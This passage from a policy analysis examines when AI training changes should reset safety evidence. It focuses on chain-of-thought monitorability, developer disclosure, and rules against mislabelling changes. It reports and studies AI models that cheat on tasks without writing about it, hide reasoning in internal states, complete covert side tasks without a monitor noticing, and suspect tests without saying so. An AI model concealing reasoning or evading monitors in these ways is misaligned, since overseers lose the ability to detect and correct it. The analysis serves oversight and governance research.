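| Share of reinforcement learning | Stages and total computation, but no required breakdown | OpenAI has published no computation figures for o3 or o4-mini |
| Source of rewards | Partly covered by training methods and design choices | Anthropic has mentioned that some rewards come from preference models |
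| Rewards that depend on the chain of thought | No specific question | Anthropic has reported accidental cases |
| Reasoning in internal states | Partly covered by the architecture | OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the reported design of GPT-6 Astra |
| Learning after release | Providers must keep documents up to date, but no specific question | Change logs, where a company publishes them |
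| Data written by other models | Required as part of data origin | Anthropic has said it trains on transcripts from earlier models |

The AI Act also requires a public summary of training content, and the official template includes a section on data generated by AI models. The summary gives outsiders some information about one of the seven facts, but they can learn most of the others only if the company chooses to disclose them.

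### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Companies have become less open overall. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers changed many indicators and added new companies, but scores also fell for most companies included in both years. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about.

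Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. IBM scored 95, which suggests that companies are secretive partly by choice, although IBM does not compete at the frontier as those three do.

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the score sheet for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, gives the company 1 point out of 20 on training data and 0 out of 9 on compute. OpenAI earned the point by naming its web crawler and explaining how websites could block it. It scored zero on disclosing the sources and purposes of its synthetic data, meaning data generated by AI models.

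Even a high score would not guarantee that outsiders could classify a training change. The index has indicators for training stages, learning objectives and architecture, but none specifically for whether rewards depended on the chain of thought.

### Why rewarding tidy reasoning weakens it as evidence

Suppose a model writes "Let's hack" before it cheats on coding tasks. If training penalises that phrase, the model can earn a higher reward either by no longer cheating or by cheating without writing about it. The second may be a smaller change, and a monitor reading the model's text would see no mention of cheating in either case.

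A developer can apply this pressure without meaning to hide anything, for example by rewarding short reasoning to save money or by penalising offensive language. Korbak and colleagues also describe less direct routes. Training the final answers to look good can affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. If human raters see the chain of thought, it may influence their ratings, which may later be used to train the reward model. A developer that repeatedly uses a monitor to find and fix cheating may also favour models whose cheating the monitor misses. A disclosure should therefore cover who or what saw the reasoning, as well as whether the developer set out to train it.

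Penalizing suspicious wording during training could greatly change the earlier risk estimate. Suppose again that the initial probability of scheming is 10%, and that an honest model always produces a clean record. If a scheming model would produce one only 10% of the time, a clean record lowers the probability of scheming to 1.1%. If the penalty raises the scheming model's chance of a clean record to 60%, the probability falls only to about 6.3%. A decider who thought it equally likely that the penalty had or had not been used would estimate about 3.7%, which is above the developer's 3% limit. Learning whether it had been used would move the estimate clearly above or below that limit.

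Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has called on companies to disclose whether and how they train against the chain of thought. When he first made this argument, OpenAI claimed that it did not, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had not addressed the question. Anthropic later addressed it in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5. Greenblatt suggested that companies worried about trade secrets could give the details to evaluators with no conflict of interest, who would publish their conclusions.

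A disclosure is better when it makes a claim someone can check, such as "No reward code or grader received the chain of thought as input." A company that says it applied no direct pressure to hide misaligned reasoning might sincerely believe it, even though it had rewarded the model for reasoning tidily.

### Anthropic's training errors

Anthropic has not always known the details of how its own models were trained. Its April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* reported that a technical error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview had let reward code read the model's chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected tasks that involved using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

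Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier mistakes of this kind. A separate technical error exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Before that, Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4 to its training signal, apparently because staff had not settled whether avoiding this was a priority.

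Anthropic had disclosed the smaller Opus 4.6 error in that model's February system card, but the account was incomplete because Anthropic had not noticed the other error. An officer who signed a statement that the smaller error was the only one would have made an honest mistake. Penalties for dishonesty would not have prevented it, so even an honest developer needs someone to check its description of its training.

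Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. Some of its tests are reassuring. For example, paraphrasing the model's written reasoning did not reduce its performance on mathematics, so the model was probably not hiding useful information in its exact wording. But on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3.8% of cases with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models.

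Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts, the model's internal activity showed signs that it suspected a test, but it didn't write this down. This is good evidence that a monitor reading only the text can miss something relevant to scheming, but it does not show that the training error was the cause. Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's largely because of other training pressures, such as a failure to distinguish clearly between private reasoning and the visible answer.

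A developer whose safety case depended on the chain of thought would have had to reconsider it because of these errors. They did less damage to Anthropic's safety argument because, as Redwood Research notes, the company's risk report did not rely heavily on monitoring the chain of thought. Redwood also doubts that these incidents are typical of Anthropic's more central safety work.

The training of earlier models can matter too. Early in the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic used transcripts from previous models. Those models had learned from older ones, including some that had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Fixing the reward code for the next model would not necessarily remove a habit acquired this way, so whoever decides would have to ask about the models that supplied the data as well as the model under review.

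### Measuring the reasoning itself

Developers could instead disclose how well the chain of thought works as evidence, without explaining how they trained it. A July 2026 workshop paper by Jacob Davies and Oliver Guest, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, proposed giving qualified outsiders access to the raw reasoning and publishing four indicators:

- naturalness, or how easily a person can read the reasoning;
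- faithfulness, or how well it matches the computation that produced the answer;
- detection, or how much harmful behaviour the monitor catches;
- uplift, or how much better a monitor performs when it can read the reasoning as well as see the model's actions.

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) updated the proposal in November. They made outside access a separate indicator and added details of the architecture to it. They then audited the public disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three fully reported uplift but only partly reported the other four indicators. The companies also used different tests and definitions, so a better score from one company doesn't necessarily mean its model is easier to monitor.

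Davies and Bearman chose indicators that mostly measure effects, rather than facts about training, partly because outsiders can check effects more easily. They gave "optimization pressure on CoT" the top score of 5 for informativeness but only 1 for external verifiability. Access to the chain of thought scored 5 on both. Davies and Bearman assigned the scores themselves and then consulted about ten researchers, so small differences mean little.

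A paradigm-change trigger based on measured effects doesn't depend on what the developer calls the training change. If the old evidence relies on readable reasoning, a readability test can check directly whether the reasoning is still readable. But faithfulness tests can miss the problem that matters most for scheming, because a model may describe its reasoning honestly on a maths puzzle and conceal it when it has something to hide. The decider still needs to know whether training gave the model a reason to conceal its reasoning.

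GPT-6 Astra illustrates the difference between knowing an effect and knowing its cause. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, published in December 2025, tracked two of the company's largest reinforcement learning runs and found no material loss of monitorability. It warned that much larger runs might produce different results. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that Astra was substantially harder to monitor than its previous models. According to Davies and Bearman, Astra could also do many more tasks without a chain of thought and had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought.

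Outsiders can see that monitoring Astra's chain of thought got worse, but they cannot tell whether the cause was a new design or more training. Media reports suggested that Astra used a "looped transformer", which passes information through the same layers several times before the model writes the next word, so the model can do more reasoning in internal states. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed these reports. If this design was the cause, a decider might reset the chain-of-thought evidence for every model that uses it. If the cause was a larger amount of ordinary reinforcement learning, the decider would need to know at what scale the evidence began to weaken.

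Greenblatt and two colleagues have since urged developers to report a model's "opaque serial depth", which could narrow this gap. This measure, which Jonah Brown-Cohen and two co-authors set out in March 2026, is the length of the longest computation a model can perform without readable intermediate steps. An outside expert could verify the figure, and the developer could publish it without revealing the whole design. If the figure were much higher than for the last cleared model, the decider would know that evidence from the chain of thought might no longer apply.

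OpenAI's disclosure was voluntary and drew considerable criticism, which supports the view that companies will sometimes publish unwelcome findings. But OpenAI still released Astra. A rule that required disclosure but attached no consequences to what was disclosed would also have allowed the release.

### Secrecy, copying and public pressure

Developers have reasons besides protecting trade secrets to hold information back. Rivals could use raw chains of thought to train their own models, which would save them much of the work of teaching a model to reason. A chain of thought may also contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its final answer, such as a step in making a weapon.

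The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also raises a safety concern. Its January 2026 issue brief declined to recommend publishing raw reasoning because public scrutiny could push developers to "sanitize" it. A company embarrassed by an offensive or legally awkward passage might train its models not to write such things, which would damage the evidence that publication was meant to reveal. Korbak and colleagues raise the same concern.

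This is a strong argument against publishing the reasoning, but not against disclosing how the developer trained it. The Forum itself advises developers, other things being equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice". A public statement about whether a developer had followed that advice would put pressure on developers to follow it.

Tiered access would answer most of the other objections. Each group would get only the information it needed:

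| Who | What they could see |
|---|---|
| The public | The classification, the reasons for it, monitorability scores, and a description of anything withheld |
| Qualified auditors and evaluators | Raw reasoning, reward code, training logs and relevant details of the architecture |
| The regulator | The auditor's findings, and the underlying records on demand |

Parts of this system already exist. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of an Anthropic risk report, drew on five passages missing from the public version and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to tell readers where its conclusions depended on this private evidence. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI has pointed out that the EU code requires signatories to give qualified evaluators adequate access, information and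 time.

Without such access, redactions can remove the part of a report that a decider most needs. In its April report, Anthropic argued that its experience with earlier models was still some evidence that Mythos Preview lacked dangerous goals. It gave this argument less weight than before because capability had increased by an unusually large amount, but said the most relevant aspects of development were similar enough for the argument to hold. This was close to a partial reset of the earlier evidence. The public cannot fully check the comparison, because Anthropic says in a footnote that it removed some of the text to protect intellectual property. The company made the missing text available to its technical staff and promised to show it to some outside reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

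Tiered access requires the public to trust people it cannot check, and it does little for evaluators outside the chosen group. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that, without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators might soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. The architecture is the hardest detail to disclose because of the risk of leaks, but a figure such as opaque serial depth could reduce the number of people who need to see the design.

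### Checking what a developer discloses

Training logs are the obvious place to start. To find out whether rewards depended on the chain of thought, an auditor could take a random sample of exactly what the reward code received. Redwood Research estimates that checking 100 samples would probably have caught the error that affected Mythos Preview. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, the chance that 100 independent samples include at least one of them is

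1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

The smaller Opus 4.6 error would have been much harder to find. At a rate of 0.01%, the same check would have had only about a 1% chance of catching it, and an auditor would have needed roughly 30,000 samples for a 95% chance. Sampling more heavily from the end of training, where that error was concentrated, would have improved the odds.

A second test can run automatically. The auditor changes only the chain of thought in a recorded episode and reruns the reward code. If the reward changes by more than its normal random variation, the code probably depends on the chain of thought. Redwood Research thinks a couple of weeks of one person's work could have produced a reasonably reliable process for catching such faults before training. This is an outsider's guess, but even ten times as much work would be a small burden compared with delaying a release.

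Both tests assume that the logs are genuine and complete. Embedded evaluators can compare the logs with internal documents and ask engineers about gaps. They might also notice a training run that the company never mentioned. But they may not find a fault that the engineers have missed.

Whistleblowers can help when someone inside the company knows that a disclosure is false, but they could not have revealed Anthropic's larger error before anyone there knew about it. SB 53 specifically protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who writes reward code may not clearly fall into that group, although other employment laws might protect them. A law on training disclosures could cover anyone who works on training, including contractors, and could make a knowingly false disclosure a reportable violation.

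Researchers are also trying to find ways to prove how a model was trained. In one approach, the developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the data and code used between them. During training, the developer gives a third party a cryptographic fingerprint of each record, so that any later change to the record can be detected. A verifier then picks a few intervals at random, reruns the training from the weights saved at the start of each, and checks whether the result matches the weights saved at the end.

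This is not yet a practical way to check a frontier model. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so the verifier must allow some mismatch, and a dishonest developer might hide a small change within that margin. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to repeat because the model generates much of its own training data by interacting with other software. Cryptographic methods can in principle prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the data, but they add so much computation that researchers have demonstrated them only on far smaller models.

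The method also proves only that the developer ran the recorded code. For Mythos Preview, a perfect proof would have confirmed that Anthropic used the reward code in its files, including the faulty code that could read the chain of thought. Someone would still have had to inspect that code and recognise the mistake.

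## Rules that reduce the gain from a false label

Access to training records makes a false label easier to expose. Rules can also ensure that a developer gains less from a false label, which would make it matter less who decides. Such rules have to address both kinds of gaming: calling a new method "incremental" to keep stale evidence, and calling a routine change "new" to drop old promises. A rule that prevents the first may do nothing to prevent the second.

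### Reset by default

Under this rule, every important training change resets the safety evidence unless the developer shows that the old evidence still applies. Doubt counts against the developer, whereas at San Onofre it helped the operator. In the earlier example with a 3% limit on the risk of scheming, the developer would have to show at least about a 79% chance that its old evidence still applied.

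The rule also changes who benefits from a small test. Suppose the developer must show that a monitor's detection rate has fallen by no more than five percentage points. It runs 40 cases of planted misbehaviour on each model, and the monitor catches 38 both times. At 95% confidence, the largest fall consistent with this result is about

1.645 × √(2 × 0.95 × 0.05/40) ≈ 8 percentage points

The developer has therefore not met its burden of proof, even though the two scores are identical. It would need slightly more than 100 cases per model to do so. Putting the burden on the developer gives it a reason to run a large test, whereas a small test would be to its advantage if an auditor had to prove that detection had fallen.

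Resetting safety evidence by default does not stop a developer from falsely claiming that a change is novel. The developer needs no proof to accept a reset, so it could accept one for a routine change whenever it would gain more from dropping its promises than it would spend on new evidence.

### A fixed list of changes

A law or safety framework could list training changes that always count as new. The list might include moving reasoning into internal states, rewarding or penalising the chain of thought, and letting the weights change after release. Whoever decides would then only have to check whether a listed change had happened, and could usually do so from training records.

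Developers could avoid the list by choosing a method its wording doesn't quite cover, and the list would go out of date. *Safety & Security Chapter*, Future of Life Institute's online edition of the EU code's safety rules, includes a July 2025 statement by the experts who led the drafting. They recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. They warned that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to track the frontier of AI development. A list maintained that way could miss a new training method for much of the method's commercial life.

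Adding an open-ended item to the list would help. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes extra reporting for any internal model trained "in a novel way that makes misalignment harder to rule out", for example one that reasons in internal states. This wording covers methods nobody has thought of yet, but applying it requires some of the judgement that a list is meant to avoid.

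If any listed change ended a developer's earlier commitments, the developer could escape them by adding a trivial reward for tidy reasoning and declaring the model new. A listed change should therefore reset the safety evidence but leave all of the developer's commitments in place.

### Keeping old commitments in force

The basic consistency rule blocks the double label. A stricter version also keeps old commitments in force until the developer replaces them with ones at least as strict, so the developer could not escape them by calling a model "new".

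But keeping the commitments in force increases the temptation to call a new method "incremental". In the earlier figures, an honest "new" label cost the developer a net $16 million. With the commitments still in force, it costs the full $56 million. The stricter version therefore works best alongside a rule that stops developers from keeping old evidence automatically.

Someone must also judge whether a new commitment is as strict as the old one. The earlier example was a promise to withhold any model with an unreadable chain of thought. Applied literally, that promise would rule out all reasoning in internal states. The developer might instead promise to withhold such a model unless another kind of monitor catches just as much planted misbehaviour. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) similarly lets a signatory replace a listed cybersecurity measure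 with an alternative that achieves the same objective, but the signatory must justify the substitution to the AI Office.

A rule that makes commitments hard to withdraw could lead developers to commit to less. An outside body could reduce that risk by approving requests to loosen commitments that prove mistaken. The rule would also need to be in a law or contract, since a developer can amend its own framework.

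### Expiry dates

Evidence could also expire after a fixed period, whether or not anything had changed. Nobody would then have to classify a training change, and repeated testing would eventually reveal slow drift.

If safety evidence has an expiry date, a developer that falsely labels a change "incremental" only postpones some of the costs it would otherwise avoid. In the earlier example, the developer would still avoid the $31 million cost of a delayed release. But it would soon have to spend $5 million on new evidence and face a $20 million expected cost from a possible bad finding. The false label would therefore save $31 million instead of $56 million, assuming a bad finding costs as much after release as before it.

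An expiry date removes invalid evidence only after a delay. If evidence lasts six months and training changes happen at random times, invalid evidence stays in use for three months on average. A developer could extend this period by making its largest changes just after a renewal.

Renewing safety evidence should also require new results. Under the European Commission's code, developers update the risk reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, or if they will release a more capable model within a month. The developer decides whether either exception applies. Setting an expiry date on evidence also does not stop a developer from dropping its commitments, and if the commitments expired too, the developer could escape them by waiting.

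### Partial resets

In a partial reset, the developer tests how well each old finding still holds and keeps only the part that the results support, regardless of what it calls the training change. The earlier 1.1% estimate assumed that a monitor would catch 90% of scheming models. If new tests showed that the monitor would catch 75%, the estimate would rise to 2.7%. At 50%, it would be 5.3%.

Existing proposals allow something similar. The EU code lets signatories reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. Delaney and colleagues ask for a targeted update when only part of a safety case has failed.

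A developer could still game the measurement, for example by planting misbehaviour that is unusually easy to catch. A scheming model might also recognise the test and behave differently. If nobody can measure whether a finding still holds, the safest option is to reset it completely. Partial resets also don't change commitments, because what a promise requires depends on its wording rather than on a detection rate.

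### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" test

The EU code contains the closest existing test of whether old evidence still applies. A developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model could qualify on cyberattack risk but not on loss of control.

The reference model must normally have been through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have received a report on it. A model already on the market when the code was published in July 2025 can qualify without that assessment. The developer must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

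The new model then has to meet three criteria:

- The developer does not "reasonably foresee any materially different systemic risk scenario".
- The model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model. The developer may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- There are "no known differences in the model's characteristics such as relevant architectural details" that the developer could reasonably foresee materially increasing the risk. It must also have no other reasonable grounds to believe the risk has materially increased.

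The reference to architecture matters when a model switches to internal reasoning, but some online editions omit it. Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, reproduces the shorter wording and notes that the official PDF is authoritative.

If a model meets the criteria for a risk, the developer does not need outside evaluators to test it for that risk. If it meets them for every identified risk, no six-monthly update is required either. In return, the developer must explain to the AI Office how both models meet the criteria. This is a form of reset by default, because a full assessment is the normal requirement and the developer has to justify an exception.

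Few new flagship models should meet the benchmark criterion, because they usually score higher than their predecessors. The criteria on scenarios and differences are easier to exploit because they depend on what the developer knows and can reasonably foresee. A developer that has never studied how internal reasoning affects scheming might truthfully say that it foresees no added risk. The code asks for a wide safety margin to allow for uncertainty but does not say how wide, and the AI Office does not have to approve the comparison before release.

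If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped. That provision does not require the developer to withdraw the newer model in the meantime.

Another part of the code comes closer to a paradigm-change trigger. In its report to the AI Office, the developer lists foreseeable conditions under which its safety justification would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, the developer must update the report. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must complete a new assessment before putting the changed version on the market. A developer could keep its list short, but the AI Office sees the report and could ask why it omits a condition, such as monitors no longer being able to read the model's chain of thought.

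### A decision tree for models used internally

Delaney and colleagues wrote their proposal for models that companies use before release, or never release at all. They designed it to fit California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code, but it has no legal force. A developer works through three questions:

1. Is the system riskier than any the developer has released publicly? If not, the proposal requires nothing further.
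2. Has anything invalidated the previous safety case? If so, the developer sends the regulator an updated one within 14 days.
3. Have three months passed since the last report? If so, the developer sends a new report even if little has changed.

The second question concerns the evidence rather than the label. The developer considers whether the model has become more able to cause harm (means), more inclined to do so (motive) or better placed to do so (opportunity). An increase in any of these calls for an update, so a training method that cast doubt on the model's motives would call for one even if the model's benchmark scores stayed the same.

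Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows what the deadline could achieve. The company began using an early version internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. If the 14 days had run from the start of internal use, a regulator would have had a report by 10 March, four weeks before the announcement. But Anthropic could have kept using the model while it wrote the report, because the proposal does not require a pause.

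Fourteen days, or ten working days, may also be too short for new tests. Under the EU code, at least 20 working days are appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. A developer would have to finish testing before it started using the model, or rely on earlier results. Delaney and colleagues allow it to reuse recent evaluations that remain valid, so the deadline could encourage a developer to decide that its old results are still valid.

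The developer answers all three questions itself. If it decides that the old safety case still holds, it doesn't have to disclose that decision until the next quarterly report, which may largely repeat the previous one. But Delaney and colleagues ask developers to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and to explain any missing evidence. Those explanations would give a regulator specific claims to question.

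### Four releases that each look small

Suppose a developer has fully tested a model that writes out all its reasoning. The developer then moves a quarter of the original reasoning into internal states in each of the next four releases. The rule requires a reset when more than a third of the total has moved since the comparison model.

The table also estimates the risk of scheming given the monitoring evidence. This estimate starts from the earlier 10% probability and assumes that the monitor's 90% catch rate falls in proportion to the drop in written reasoning.

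| Model | Reasoning still written | Moved since previous release | Moved since last fully tested model | Supported risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | – | – | 1.1% |
| Release 1 | 75% | 25 points | 25 points | 3.5% |
| Release 2 | 50% | 25 points | 50 points: reset | 5.8% |
| Release 3 | 25% | 25 points | 25 points | 7.9% |
| Release 4 | 0% | 25 points | 50 points: reset | 10% |

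When the developer compares each model with the previous release, the change never exceeds 25 points. Release 4 therefore inherits evidence from a model that wrote everything down, although Release 4 writes nothing for its monitor to read. The developer still reports a risk of 1.1%.

If each release is compared with the last fully tested model, Release 2 triggers a reset. The developer must then find evidence that doesn't depend on reading the chain of thought, such as new stealth tests. Once the developer has fully tested Release 2, later releases are compared with it, and the next reset comes at Release 4.

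Even this comparison fails to flag Release 1, although its estimated risk is already above the developer's 3% limit. A partial reset would reveal the problem, because the developer would have to recalculate the risk using the monitor's lower catch rate. The true risk could be higher than that estimate if a scheming model moved its most incriminating reasoning out of the text first.

Changing the unit of measurement would not solve the problem. If the rule measured the share of the previous release's written reasoning that had disappeared, Release 3 would trigger a reset because it lost half. But the developer could instead remove a quarter of what remained in each release, which would leave only about 10% after eight releases without any of them triggering a reset.

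The EU code largely prevents this chain of comparisons, because a release that used the exemption has not completed a full assessment and so cannot serve as the next reference model. The internal-use proposal is more vulnerable to it. Its first question is how a model compares with the developer's public releases, and its second is what has changed since the previous report. Release 1 therefore becomes part of the baseline for Release 2 once it is public. Delaney and colleagues recognise that small changes can add up, and they rely on quarterly reports to catch them. Those reports would work better if each compared the current model with the last model that had a comprehensive safety case.

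According to Lee and colleagues, a more general weakness of "no worse than baseline" arguments is that often nobody has formally certified the baseline. Release 3 would have this problem if the developer compared it only with an untested Release 2.

### How much still depends on the decider

The next table applies each rule separately to the earlier figures, with separate clauses for evidence and commitments and no penalties.

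| Rule | Saving from a false "incremental" label | Gain from dropping old commitments | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $56 million | $40 million | Whether the change is new |
| Reset by default | None, if the decider rejects a weak case for continuity | $40 million | Whether the old evidence still applies |
| Fixed list | None for listed changes; $56 million for others | $40 million | Whether a listed change happened |
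| Old commitments stay in force | $56 million | None | Whether replacements are as strict |
| Expiry | $31 million | $40 million | Whether the renewal contains new evidence |
| Partial reset | Falls as more of the old evidence fails | $40 million | Whether the tests measure the right thing |

No single rule removes both gains from a false label. Resetting by default and keeping old commitments in force could together do so, but only if whoever decides is willing to reject a weak argument that the old evidence still applies. If the developer decides, it only has to convince itself. Partial resets have the same problem when the developer chooses the tests.

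Fixed lists and expiry dates are more useful where developers classify their own changes, because these rules depend less on who decides. Outsiders can check whether a date has passed or, with access to the records, whether the reward code has changed. Resetting by default and partial resets offer more protection, but they require an independent decider who can judge the evidence.

### The cost of stricter rules

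Strict rules would cause some needless resets. If a developer makes ten important training changes a year and only one undermines its old evidence, full resets for the other nine would cost $324 million, with each reset costing $31 million for the delay and $5 million for new evidence. If a three-day test could show that the old evidence still applied, the delays for those nine changes would cost about $30 million. Such a test may be able to check whether the chain of thought is still readable, but probably not every assumption about scheming.

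Resets could also delay safety improvements. If a developer found that its reward code could read the chain of thought, fixing the code would be a training change, and the faulty model might stay in use while the developer tested its replacement. A rule could allow urgent fixes with a short interim report and full evidence later. The European Commission's code similarly lets a developer deliver its full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report and the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. A regulator would have to guard against developers describing ordinary upgrades as urgent safety fixes.

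Developers might also avoid safer training methods because they are new. Suppose a new method lowers the starting probability of scheming from 10% to 5%, but accumulated evidence has already lowered the old method's estimate to 1.1%. The new method looks riskier, at 5%, until the developer tests it. Equally strong evidence for the new method would lower its estimate to about 0.5%, but a developer that could not accept the delay might never gather it.

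Caution about new methods is partly justified, since an untested method might be less safe than its designers expect. Expiry dates would reduce the bias towards old methods by making developers renew the evidence for those too. Sharing evidence could also help. Under the EU code, a developer may use another company's model as its reference if it has full access to that model's weights and the other information needed for an assessment. But the first company to adopt a safer method would still bear most of the cost, and it might not want to give competitors that much access.
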